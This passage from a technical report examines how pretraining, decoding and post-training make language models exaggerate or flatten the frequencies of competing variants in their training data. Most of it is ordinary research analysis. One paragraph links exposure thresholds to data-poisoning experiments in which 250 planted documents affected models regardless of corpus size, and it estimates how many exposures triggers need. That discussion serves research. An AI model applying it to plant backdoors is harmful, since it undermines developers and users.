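A1 and A2 each still appear 70% of the time, but both complete forms become less common. The majority form falls from 70% to 49% and the minority form from 30% to 9%. The other 42% of the model's output consists of new forms that nobody in the corpus uses. As before, the model's entropy (1.222 nats) equals the data's entropy (0.611) plus the forward KL divergence (0.611).

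This is anti-conformist copying when counted over all outputs, because the majority form's share falls from 70% to 49%, but it is conformist when counted over the intact forms only. The majority form makes up 49 of every 58 intact outputs, or 84.5%. The exponent formula gives the same figure for 70% at f = 2, because choosing two parts separately squares each form's frequency, and discarding the mixtures rescales the squares to add up to 1. With three parts, the exponent would be 3 and the majority form would make up 92.7% of the intact forms, although only 37% of all outputs would be intact.

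Which count matters depends on whether the mixtures are kept. If a developer discards malformed outputs, such as code that fails to run because it combines two incompatible conventions, the remaining outputs overrepresent the majority variant, even though the model has learned the frequency of each part correctly.

The effect is small unless the model loses much of the link. In the following table, a model that keeps 90% of the link has probabilities 90% of the way from those it would have if it ignored the first part to those it would have if it relied on it completely. After A1, for instance, it gives A2 a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.70 if it ignored the first part and 1 if it relied on it completely.

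| Link kept | A1A2 | B1B2 | Mixtures | A1A2 as a share of intact forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 67.9% | 27.9% | 4.2% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% | 75.3% |
| 0% | 49.0% | 9.0% | 42.0% | 84.5% |

Language models are autoregressive, so each prediction can depend on all the tokens before it. If A1 and A2 are neighbouring tokens, even a simple table of word pairs would preserve the link between them, and a language model would lose it only if its prediction did not depend on the previous token. The model is more likely to lose the link when the parts are far apart, when the link holds only for one name or topic among thousands, or when the model learned each part from different documents. The spelling tests fit the first case, because T5 and GPT-2 lost much of the link only when other words came between the two spellings.

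A model that produces several parts at once cannot use one part to choose another. An autoregressive model predicts one token at a time, but its last layer can impose a similar restriction on the prediction of a single token.

### The softmax bottleneck

To predict the next token, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It also stores a list of the same length, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. These scores go into softmax.

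Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, showed that the length of these lists limits which distributions a model can express. The true log-probabilities can be put in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If the lists have d numbers and the rank is greater than d + 1, the model must get at least one context wrong, however powerful the rest of the network is. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, traced the limit to the exponential function inside softmax. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the model's log-probabilities are its scores shifted by one constant for each context, which adds at most one to the rank.

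In 2017 the lists usually had a few hundred numbers, while a vocabulary could have 100,000 tokens. Whether the limit mattered depended on the true rank for human language, which nobody can measure. Yang and colleagues argued that this rank was high because predictions depend heavily on context. For example, "Korea" often follows "North" in international news but seldom in a textbook on American history.

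Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, gave a concrete example. In a sentence about a jester who debates whether to bow first to the king or to the woman, the next word should be "king" or "woman" with about equal probability. But the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, so that the difference between "king" and "man" is about the same as that between "queen" and "woman". If the parallelogram were exact, the scores of "king" and "woman" would always add up to the same total as those of "queen" and "man". After softmax, this becomes

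P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man).

If the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" formed an exact parallelogram, the model could not favour both "king" and "woman" over the other two. If it gave "king" and "woman" equal probabilities, "queen" and "man" would together get at least as much. In Chang and McCallum's illustration, GPT-2 gives "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1, where the ideal would be 0.4 each for "woman" and "king". With an exact parallelogram, those three figures would leave "king" only 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.04.

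The two-part example also applies within a single token. "King" combines royal with male, and "woman" combines common with female. Consider a model whose vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram. If 70% of the passages in some context continued with "king" and 30% with "woman", cross-entropy training would bring this model to 49% "king", 9% "woman" and 21% each for "queen" and "man". It would match the proportions of royal and male words but lose the correlation between the two traits.

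Real embeddings form only rough parallelograms, so the errors should be smaller. The problem arises when the embeddings of likely words surround those of unlikely ones. Two variants alone never cause it, because a model can give any two tokens any ratio as long as their embeddings differ. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, explain that Chang and McCallum extended the result from parallelograms to other groups of words whose embeddings lie near a common plane or other small subspace. Another of their examples is a sentence about a favourite actor named Ryan, which could continue with "Reynolds", "Gosling" or several other surnames.

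Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes, in which the model computes several hidden states for each context, turns each into its own set of probabilities and takes a weighted average. One hidden state could then stand for "king" and another for "woman", with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In recurrent networks with about 22 million parameters, the change lowered perplexity on a standard test of English newspaper text from 57.3 to 54.4. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.05 nats per word.

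Later work found smaller gains in larger models and cast doubt on rank as the explanation. Chang and colleagues tried a remedy on GPT-2 that needs less computation, using separate hidden states for words already in the text and for the likeliest other candidates. On Wikipedia text it reduced the loss by about 0.036 nats for the version with 125 million parameters and 0.021 nats for the one with 356 million, though part of this may be due to the 6 to 9% more parameters in the modified models. They also found that the bottleneck persisted in GPT-3.5, a much larger model. In extensive experiments, Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen's *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* did not find the strong correlation between rank and perplexity that the earlier successes had suggested. The bottleneck therefore limits what a model can express, but the evidence doesn't show that it is a major cause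 of distorted proportions in large models.

Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026) report larger gains from a design that relieves the softmax bottleneck. Their *MultiHashFormer* replaces each token's embedding with a signature of three or four ID numbers, each drawn from a list of 10,240 or 16,384, which raises the limit on rank well above the length of the hidden state. With 3 billion parameters, the four-number version beat an ordinary model on all ten benchmark tasks, and it scored 37.3% against 28.6% on one that asks for the last word of a passage. Xue and colleagues credit much of this improvement to relieving the bottleneck, but they trained each model only once and did not test that explanation separately. With 100 million parameters, adding layers to an ordinary model helped more than using signatures on most tasks.

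The published equations also imply that this design distorts proportions. The model predicts a token's four ID numbers in sequence, but it passes an average over all possible IDs from one prediction to the next, not the ID it has chosen. The ID numbers are therefore independent given the text so far, and a token's probability in training is the product of their probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the passages in some context continue with token A and 30% with token B, and that the two have no ID number in common. The loss is then lowest when each of the four predictions is split 70/30, which gives A a probability of 0.7⁴, or 0.240, and B 0.3⁴, or 0.008.

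The other 75% goes to combinations of ID numbers that almost never correspond to a real token. When the model generates text, the program excludes those combinations and rescales the rest, so A ends up with 0.240 / 0.248, or 96.7%. This is strict conformist copying, with each frequency raised to the fourth power, or to the third in the version with three ID numbers. The training loss doesn't prevent this because it applies to the probabilities before rescaling. Xue and colleagues do not report how their models divide probability between competing tokens, and most of their benchmarks depend on which answer ranks first. Raising two frequencies to the same power doesn't change their order, so such benchmarks could not reveal the exaggeration.

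## Does the course of training favour common variants over rare ones?

Even a model with enough capacity to match every proportion in its corpus approaches those proportions gradually, so if training stops early, the remaining error depends on where the model started. A model that starts by giving each variant equal probability will understate majorities. If it starts from what it has learned in similar contexts, it will overstate the variants that are common there.

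### Starting from even odds

A new model gives every token nearly the same score, so two spellings start at roughly equal odds. Suppose 70% of passages contain variant A, and each passage changes A's log-odds by a tenth of the gap between the outcome and the model's prediction. On average, the probability of A reaches 0.60 after about 28 passages, 0.65 after 58 and 0.69 after 131. Learning slows because the average update shrinks as the probability nears 0.70. If training stops at 0.60, the model is anti-conformist, with an exponent f of about 0.48. It would understate B in the same way if B had the majority.

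Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, also flattens the proportions here. If it pulls A's log-odds z towards zero with a strength of λz, training comes to rest where

0.7 − q = λz.

At λ = 0.1, this gives A a probability of 0.64.

Label smoothing replaces the observed token in the loss with a blend, for example 90% on that token and 10% spread evenly over the vocabulary. Suppose A appears 70% of the time and B 30%. If the vocabulary contained only A and B, the probability of A that minimises the loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68. With 100,000 tokens, A gets 0.63 and B gets 0.27, and nearly all of the remaining 10% goes to other tokens. The ratio of A to B stays at 7 to 3, so label smoothing hardly changes the relative probabilities of two variants in a real language model.

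### Starting from the habits of similar contexts

When two variants compete in the same context, a model can't learn one before the other, because learning the probability of one also means learning the probability of the other. Across contexts, however, a model learns patterns that many contexts share before it learns the exceptions. Its prediction for a rare fact therefore often starts at the frequencies typical of similar contexts, and training has to move it away from them.

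Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained transformers on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birthplace and employer, in varying words, and the researchers tested the models on wordings they had not seen for that person. The models very quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was in the whole population. Their loss then stayed level for a long time, at the value an ideal model would reach if it knew these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The models learned each person's birthplace, employer and other facts only after this plateau.

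If 2% of the people were born in Cairo, a model on the plateau should give Cairo a probability of about 2% for everyone. Its predictions would match the population's proportions but still be wrong about almost every person's birthplace.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the models were learning to direct their attention to the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model took longest to learn the facts about the rarest people.

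When the models began to learn individual facts, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in their training corpus. The best prediction for such people is the population's frequencies, which the models had given during the plateau. Further training therefore made the models more accurate about people in the corpus, but moved their predictions for everyone else away from the population's frequencies.

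Weight decay also works differently when a rare context starts from a shared habit. Suppose that "Smith" occurs in 95% of the passages that could contain either surname and "Smyth" in 5%, and that one woman, Ann, is always Ann Smyth. A model that knows the overall frequencies but nothing about Ann gives "Smyth" a probability of 0.05. To learn her name, it has to raise the log-odds on "Smyth" by some amount w in her passages alone. If q is the model's probability for "Smyth" there, each of her n passages pushes w up by 1 − q, while weight decay pulls w back in proportion to its size. With a decay constant of 5, training comes to rest where

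n(1 − q) = 5w.

| Passages about Ann | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for "Smyth" | 5% | 11% | 21% | 65% | 94% |

All of Ann's passages use "Smyth", so a proportional model would give it 100% as soon as she appeared. Weight decay pulls the probability towards the more common surname, because the model predicts that surname when w is small. In the 70/30 example, the same weight decay setting pulled the model towards even odds.

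Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, found that weight decay raises the loss on rare tokens in real networks. They trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the average loss from 0.051 to 0.068, but the loss averaged equally over every token in the vocabulary rose from 0.066 to 0.163. At a more usual weight decay of 0.1, this equally weighted loss was only 0.070. The very low losses show that the models had nearly memorised the reviews, so the experiment is better evidence about storing rare tokens than about predicting them in new text.

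Rare tokens also tend to be learned more slowly, and how much more slowly depends on the method of adjusting the parameters. Under plain gradient descent, each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, and a context that is a thousand times rarer contributes a thousand times less to the average loss. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that this slows the learning of infrequent words. Adam, the usual method for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, which makes it less sensitive to the imbalance. But Pinto and colleagues used a version of Adam, and their models still learned frequent tokens faster.

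### How many times must a model see a rare fact?

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The gap was not simply due to rare questions being harder, since people did best on the rare ones in a second set of questions. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without the documents for some of the questions, and its accuracy fell sharply on those that had originally had many. Their counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents they checked contained enough information to answer the question.

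Lu and Zhang (2026) have since controlled the number of exposures directly. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, they mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text to make a corpus of one billion tokens, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. A model with about 42 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

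But the number of exposures is not enough to predict what a model learns. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the corpus, and its recall improved steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, recall was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

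Counting exposures per billion tokens reconciles this result with Lu and Zhang's finding that 100 exposures are plenty. Gu and colleagues' 3,000 exposures were spread over 512 billion tokens, or about six per billion. Lu and Zhang's model also rarely learned facts that occurred eight times or fewer per billion. The comparison is loose because the experiments differed in model size and in the number of facts to learn.

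Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by how a model with limited capacity minimises its loss. If a fact accounts for a share s of the corpus, using one bit of storage on it lowers the average loss by s bits. The same bit could instead improve the model's predictions of web text, but that gain shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. A model that minimises its loss therefore stores nothing about facts whose share is below that gain. In the experiments, the threshold was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −1.15, so doubling a model's size lowered the threshold by a factor of about 2.2.

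A model can therefore learn more facts when some are removed from its training data. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from a mixture with biographies of 1.28 million people. When the researchers kept a random half of the people and gave their biographies the same share of the corpus as the full set had, accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, each person appeared less often than when half were kept, and accuracy was again close to zero.

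*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether memorisation depends on a text's number of copies or its share of the corpus. The team inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each. For the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly all tasks. This model also memorised more than a 1-billion-parameter model.

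A threshold set by a variant's share of the corpus can look like one set by its count when models and corpora grow together. This may explain why 250 planted documents had a similar effect in every corpus in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, who trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. If Gu and colleagues' exponent applies, a model with twenty times as many parameters can learn from frequencies about 32 times lower. With twenty times as much text, it would then need only about a third fewer exposures, a nearly constant number. This estimate extrapolates from facts in small models to triggers in larger ones.

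Memorisation also depends on when the copies appear in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout. Two variants with equal shares of a corpus could therefore end up with unequal probabilities if one occurs mostly late in training. Developers normally shuffle their corpora, which prevents this.

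A model can forget facts while its training loss keeps falling. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes models pretrained further on new documents. Their recall of frequently mentioned entities improved briefly and then declined, while they learned little or nothing about rare ones. In the longest run, with a 1-billion-parameter model, recall peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed, although the loss on those documents never rose.

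By the argument above, a model that has not learned a rare fact should give the answer typical of similar questions. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) provides weak evidence for this. In about 40 to 70% of wrong answers, the model named a more popular entity than the correct one. The evidence is weak because a wrong answer chosen without regard to popularity would be more popular than the correct one about half the time, and more often if the correct answers to missed questions tend to be obscure.

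*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) proposes a better measure. It compares how often a model gives the popular answer when a less popular one is correct with how often it gives the popular answer when that answer is correct. A model that used its context perfectly would score zero, no matter how much more common the popular answer was.

### Repeated passages

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, report what looks like a strong exaggeration of frequency. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared word for word. They scaled the counts to an output as large as the corpus, so that they could be compared with the number of copies in the training data. On average, the models generated a sequence with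 ten copies about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, whereas a proportional model would generate it ten times as often. If the relation is a power law, its exponent is about 3.

This is not conformist copying in the strict sense, because the models generated even the most repeated sequences less often than they appeared in the corpus, and most of the missing probability went to new text. The sequences were also not competing variants of the same thing.

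A small effect on each token could compound into this exaggeration. A 100-character sequence has about 25 tokens, and their probabilities multiply. If ten copies raise the typical token's probability from 0.60 to 0.79, the whole sequence becomes about 970 times as likely. But this explanation alone predicts a steeper curve for longer sequences, and the researchers found nearly the same curve at every length they tried. Perhaps a few uncertain tokens near the start account for most of the increase, and the rest are easy to predict once the opening has identified the passage.

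Stopping training early neither created nor removed the preference for common variants. Doubling the number of passes through the corpus roughly tripled the rate of exact copying, regardless of how many copies of a sequence the corpus contained. More training therefore brought the copying rates of all sequences closer to their true frequencies but left the ratio between the rates for common and rare sequences unchanged.

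Later work confirms that repetition increases memorisation. In *Hubble*, the researchers chose the number of copies of each passage at random, so the effect can't be explained by developers' corpora repeating the passages that are easiest to learn. A review in *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect the most widely supported finding in the field and adds that larger models need fewer repetitions. These results don't settle whether the exponent is 3. *Merlin* (2026) cites work in which memorisation rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same amount. That work tested whether models could continue a passage from its opening, while Kandpal and colleagues counted passages in text generated without a prompt.

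The apparent threshold for copying a passage depends partly on the measure. In *Hubble*, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, but exact reproduction increased only with sixteen or more copies. However, Gu and colleagues also found the threshold for facts in the loss, which is a continuous measure.

*Hubble* also comes close to testing for conformist copying of repeated text. Its researchers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted a randomly chosen sentence from each pair into the training data, and checked whether the model preferred it to the other. The chosen sentence therefore made up 100% of its pair's insertions. Inserting one sentence 70 times and the other 30 times would show whether the model exaggerates the majority when both are present.

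### Rare classes and compressed models

Research on image classifiers had already shown that networks do worse on classes with few examples. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analyses the last layer of networks trained for a very long time on unbalanced data. It predicts an effect called minority collapse, which its experiments confirmed. Pinto and colleagues explain that if the imbalance is severe enough, the weights for the rare classes merge and the network can no longer tell those classes apart.

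If the weights for several rare words merged in the same way, a language model would give those words equal probabilities in every context, so it would lose the differences among rare variants but keep those among common ones. However, each image in these studies has one correct class, so a loss of accuracy on rare classes does not show how a network would divide probability between two valid variants.

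Developers often make trained models cheaper to run by pruning, which removes parameters, or quantization, which stores them with fewer digits. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that such compression could greatly change a network's answers on a small subset of images while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that, in medical images, pruning generally harmed the recognition of rare diseases earlier and more severely than that of common ones, for every pruning method tested. The paper suggests that networks represent common diseases in several redundant ways, so they can still recognise these diseases after losing some parameters.

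Lu and Zhang found a similar effect when they trained with low-precision arithmetic. On biographies alone, training in a 4-bit format took 1.32 times as many exposures as 16-bit training to reach the same recall, although the loss was only about 0.5% higher. With biographies mixed into web text, it took 1.52 times as many, and the loss was about 2% higher.

The average loss hides this effect because it depends mainly on frequent facts. In the biographies-only corpus, equal numbers of people appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, so the most frequent ninth of people supplied half of all the tokens that stated facts. A model learns those facts with either kind of arithmetic. At equal loss, the 4-bit format still needed about 1.2 times as many exposures.

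### Which way each mechanism pushes

The table sorts these mechanisms by their effect on a variant's probability. The mechanisms in the last group depend on how often a context occurs, not on how common a variant is within it. For example, Ann's surname is "Smyth" in all of her passages, whether there are five or five hundred.

| Direction | Mechanisms | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Towards even shares | early stopping, weight decay | the variants start at equal odds in that context |
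| Towards the common variant | early stopping, weight decay | the context is rare and the model starts from the habits of similar ones |
| Depends on how often the context or passage occurs | learning single facts, exact copying of passages, low-precision training | the threshold also depends on the size of the model and the corpus |

Pruning belongs in the second group if a pruned network that gets worse at recognising a rare class tends to choose a common one instead, but accuracy figures alone cannot show whether it does.

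A model can favour the common variant in some contexts and still get the overall shares right, as in the earlier example of the two communities. Detecting this requires measuring rare contexts, such as Ann's passages, separately.

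## What do decoding and post-training do to the proportions?

Even if a model learns in pretraining to copy variants in proportion to their frequency, post-training and decoding can each make it produce the majority variant more often than its share of the training data. Most developers put the model through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, people's preferences between answers or rewards for correct answers. A decoding program then picks tokens from the resulting probabilities.

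### Temperature as a conformity exponent

To apply a temperature T, the program divides all of the model's scores by T before softmax. Dividing a score by T raises its exponential to the power 1/T, so a variant with probability q ends up with

q^(1/T) / Σ q^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. This is the exponent formula that Kunst and Mesoudi use for conformist learners, with f = 1/T. A temperature below 1 therefore makes the output conformist in the strict sense, relative to what the model has learned, and a temperature above 1 makes it anti-conformist.

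| Temperature | Exponent f | Variant at 70% | Variant at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 77% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84.5% | 99.7% |
| approaching 0 | no upper limit | 100% | 100% |

Rare variants lose the largest fraction of their share. At T = 0.7, a variant at 30% falls to 23%, but one at 5% falls to 1.5%. A low temperature also magnifies content biases. If a model prefers one of two equally common spellings by 60 to 40, it will produce that spelling 69% of the time at T = 0.5.

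A temperature below 1 exaggerates the majority in each context, which may not be the majority in the corpus. In the earlier example of a thousand documents, 30% used "-ise", mostly after "colour". At T = 0.5, a perfect model raises "-ise" after "colour" from 88.5% to 98.3% and cuts it elsewhere from 4.3% to 0.2%. If the prompts have the same mix as the documents, "-ise" still makes up 30% of the output, but unusual combinations, such as "-ise" without "colour", almost disappear. A model that ignored the context would cut "-ise" to 15.5% everywhere.

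Temperature applies to one token at a time, so it matches the exponent formula exactly only if the variants diverge at a single token and each has its own token there. Suppose 40% of the passages in some context continue with "Boston", 35% with "New York" and 25% with "New Jersey", and each word is one token. The first token is "New" with probability 60% and "Boston" with probability 40%, which T = 0.5 changes to 69% and 31%. If the first token is "New", the temperature then also sharpens the choice between "York" and "Jersey".

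| | Corpus | Exponent formula applied to whole names, f = 2 | Token by token, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 40% | 46% | 31% |
| New York | 35% | 36% | 46% |
| New Jersey | 25% | 18% | 23% |

The two names that begin with "New" pool their probability at the first token, so sharpening favours them as a group. Boston, the most common variant, loses nine points, which is anti-conformist copying at a setting that normally produces conformist copying. An answer with several wordings can instead lose probability. If it has three wordings at 20% each, all with different first tokens, and the only other answer has one wording at 40%, then T = 0.5 cuts its total from 60% to 43%.

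### Searching for the most probable text

As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always gives the most common variant if the variants diverge at a single token. But in the city example it gives "New York", because "New" beats "Boston" at the first step. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts as it goes and returns the one with the highest total probability. Keeping two texts would be enough to find "Boston". Both methods give every user who enters the same prompt the same variant.

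*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) measured this effect by comparing recall under sampling and beam search. Recall is the share of a word's occurrences in the reference translations that the system also produced. For "she" it was 0.35 with sampling and 0.04 with beam search, and for "her" it was 0.33 and 0.02. Beam search replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced male ones with female ones. It also did worse on rare words.

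We would expect this pattern from a model that gives the female pronoun about a third of the probability where the source sentence leaves the gender open. Sampling would then choose it about a third of the time, and a search for the most probable text would hardly ever choose it. But recall measures agreement with particular translations, not the pronoun's share of the training data, so the figures can't show whether sampling produced pronouns in proportion to their frequency in that data.

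Maximising probability during decoding also makes longer texts worse. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that beam search and similar methods produce writing that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. It proposes nucleus sampling instead, which has since become a common setting.

### Cutting off the tail

*What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen cut-off. Nucleus sampling discards all other tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from them. If two variants have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a cut-off of 0.9 keeps both, and their proportions do not change. A cut-off just below 0.7 keeps only the majority. At exactly 0.7, this definition keeps both variants, but a program that only requires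 the sum to reach the cut-off drops the minority.

With two variants and a cut-off of 0.9, the transmission curve for nucleus sampling therefore follows the diagonal between 10% and 90% and jumps to 0 or 1 outside that range. Sampling is proportional for moderate majorities but always produces the majority variant for larger ones, so a test at 70/30 would show only proportional copying.

The argument for truncation is that models give some probability to continuations that make no sense, as Krestnikov's small models did on an error-free corpus. This adds up over a long text. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, only 37% of hundred-token passages will contain none, and if the chance is 5%, fewer than 1% will. Truncation can also restore the right proportions. Suppose two variants should appear 70% and 30% of the time, but a model gives them 66.5% and 28.5% and spreads the other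 5% over thousands of tokens. A cut-off of 0.9 removes those tokens and rescales the variants to 70% and 30%.

But the program uses only the size of each probability, so it can't distinguish leaked probability from a real but rare variant. If 95% of writers spell a word one way and 5% spell it another way, a cut-off of 0.9 removes the second spelling, whether it is a mistake or a legitimate variant.

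Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, though it may still discard tokens that are possible. They also use the softmax bottleneck, a known source of error, to prove without a threshold that certain tokens are possible. Their method beat threshold-based ones in automatic and human evaluations of open-ended text, at settings close to greedy decoding.

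### What preference training does to a 51% majority

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining on a much smaller set of example conversations. It therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in those examples. Training on people's preferences has a different optimum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

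e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 51% of people prefer answer 1, its score is slightly higher, and a model that only maximises the average score will always give answer 1. The right-or-wrong loss also turns 51% into 100%.

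Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is β times the reverse KL divergence between the two. With this penalty, the best attainable model satisfies

new odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β).

If the reference model gives answer 1 a probability of 70% and 70% of people prefer it, then β = 1 gives it odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 84.5%, the same as the exponent formula with f = 2. A weaker penalty of β = 0.5 gives 92.7%, and β = 0.1 gives 99.99%.

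Despite the resemblance, this is a content bias in this report's terms, because the preference odds multiply the reference odds by the same factor whether answer 1 is common or rare. If the reference model gave answer 1 a probability of 30% and people's preference for it stayed at 70%, the result at β = 1 would be 50%, a gain for the minority variant. Preference training systematically exaggerates majorities only if people tend to prefer what is already common. There is some evidence that they do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work in which annotators favoured answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even among answers matched for correctness.

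Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where a reference model gives one answer almost no probability, so that no ordinary preference can restore it. To see how often this happens, they drew random pairs of answers from the open models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, the reference model's probability for one answer against the other was close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more even.

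Xiao and colleagues suspect that part of this contrast comes from length, since a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. The experiment therefore shows that particular wordings can collapse, but it is weaker evidence that minority opinions do, because the same opinion can be worded in many other ways.

Their remedy replaces the penalty with an entropy bonus. The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward, so it reproduces a 70/30 preference whatever the pretrained odds were. Because an entropy bonus also rewards gibberish, they apply it only to answers that the reference model finds sufficiently probable. The average divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so most of the mismatch remained.

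### Distillation from a larger model

Developers also use distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Many recent methods minimise reverse KL, which allows the student to drop some of the teacher's variants. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured this loss of variety on competition mathematics problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter student wrote solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored each token. In the teacher's own solutions, 18.5% of tokens came at points where several continuations were plausible (an entropy of at least 1), compared with 6.8% for the distilled student.

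Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain preserved more of this variety. It also raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts solved a problem, by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points depending on the student's size. The lost variants therefore included useful ways to solve the problems.

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, found that students trained on reverse KL were more confident than their teacher. Their average confidence was 0.91, compared with 0.75 under forward KL, and the share of distinct word pairs in their output was 0.600, compared with 0.755. Luong and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in how reverse KL handles a student that can't match the teacher everywhere.

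Consider a teacher that gives A 70%, B 20% and C 10%, and a student that always gets the ratio of B to C the wrong way round. Under forward KL, the student's best probability for A is still 0.70. Under reverse KL, the penalty for the wrong ratio is weighted by the probability that the student gives to B and C together, so the student can reduce the penalty by moving probability to A. The best odds on A are then

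(7/3) × e^K,

where K, the reverse divergence between the student's and the teacher's split of B and C, is 0.231 nats. This gives A a probability of 74.6%. The majority variant grows because the student has the minorities wrong, even though nothing prevents it from getting A right.

### Base models against their post-trained versions

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. They asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from every model. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and one of them gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their divergence from the uniform distribution was roughly ten times smaller than that of the post-trained models.

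They then had the models play two games against a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In hide and seek, a perfectly unpredictable player would win about 86% of rounds. In rock paper scissors, it would have a net score (wins minus losses) of zero. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter models. Tulu is a published post-training recipe.

| | Base | Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | Tulu, full recipe | Meta's own post-training |
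|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and seek, rounds won | 75.5% | 53.1% | 33.2% | 31.0% |
| Rock paper scissors, net score in points | −15.0 | −21.3 | −33.6 | −50.1 |

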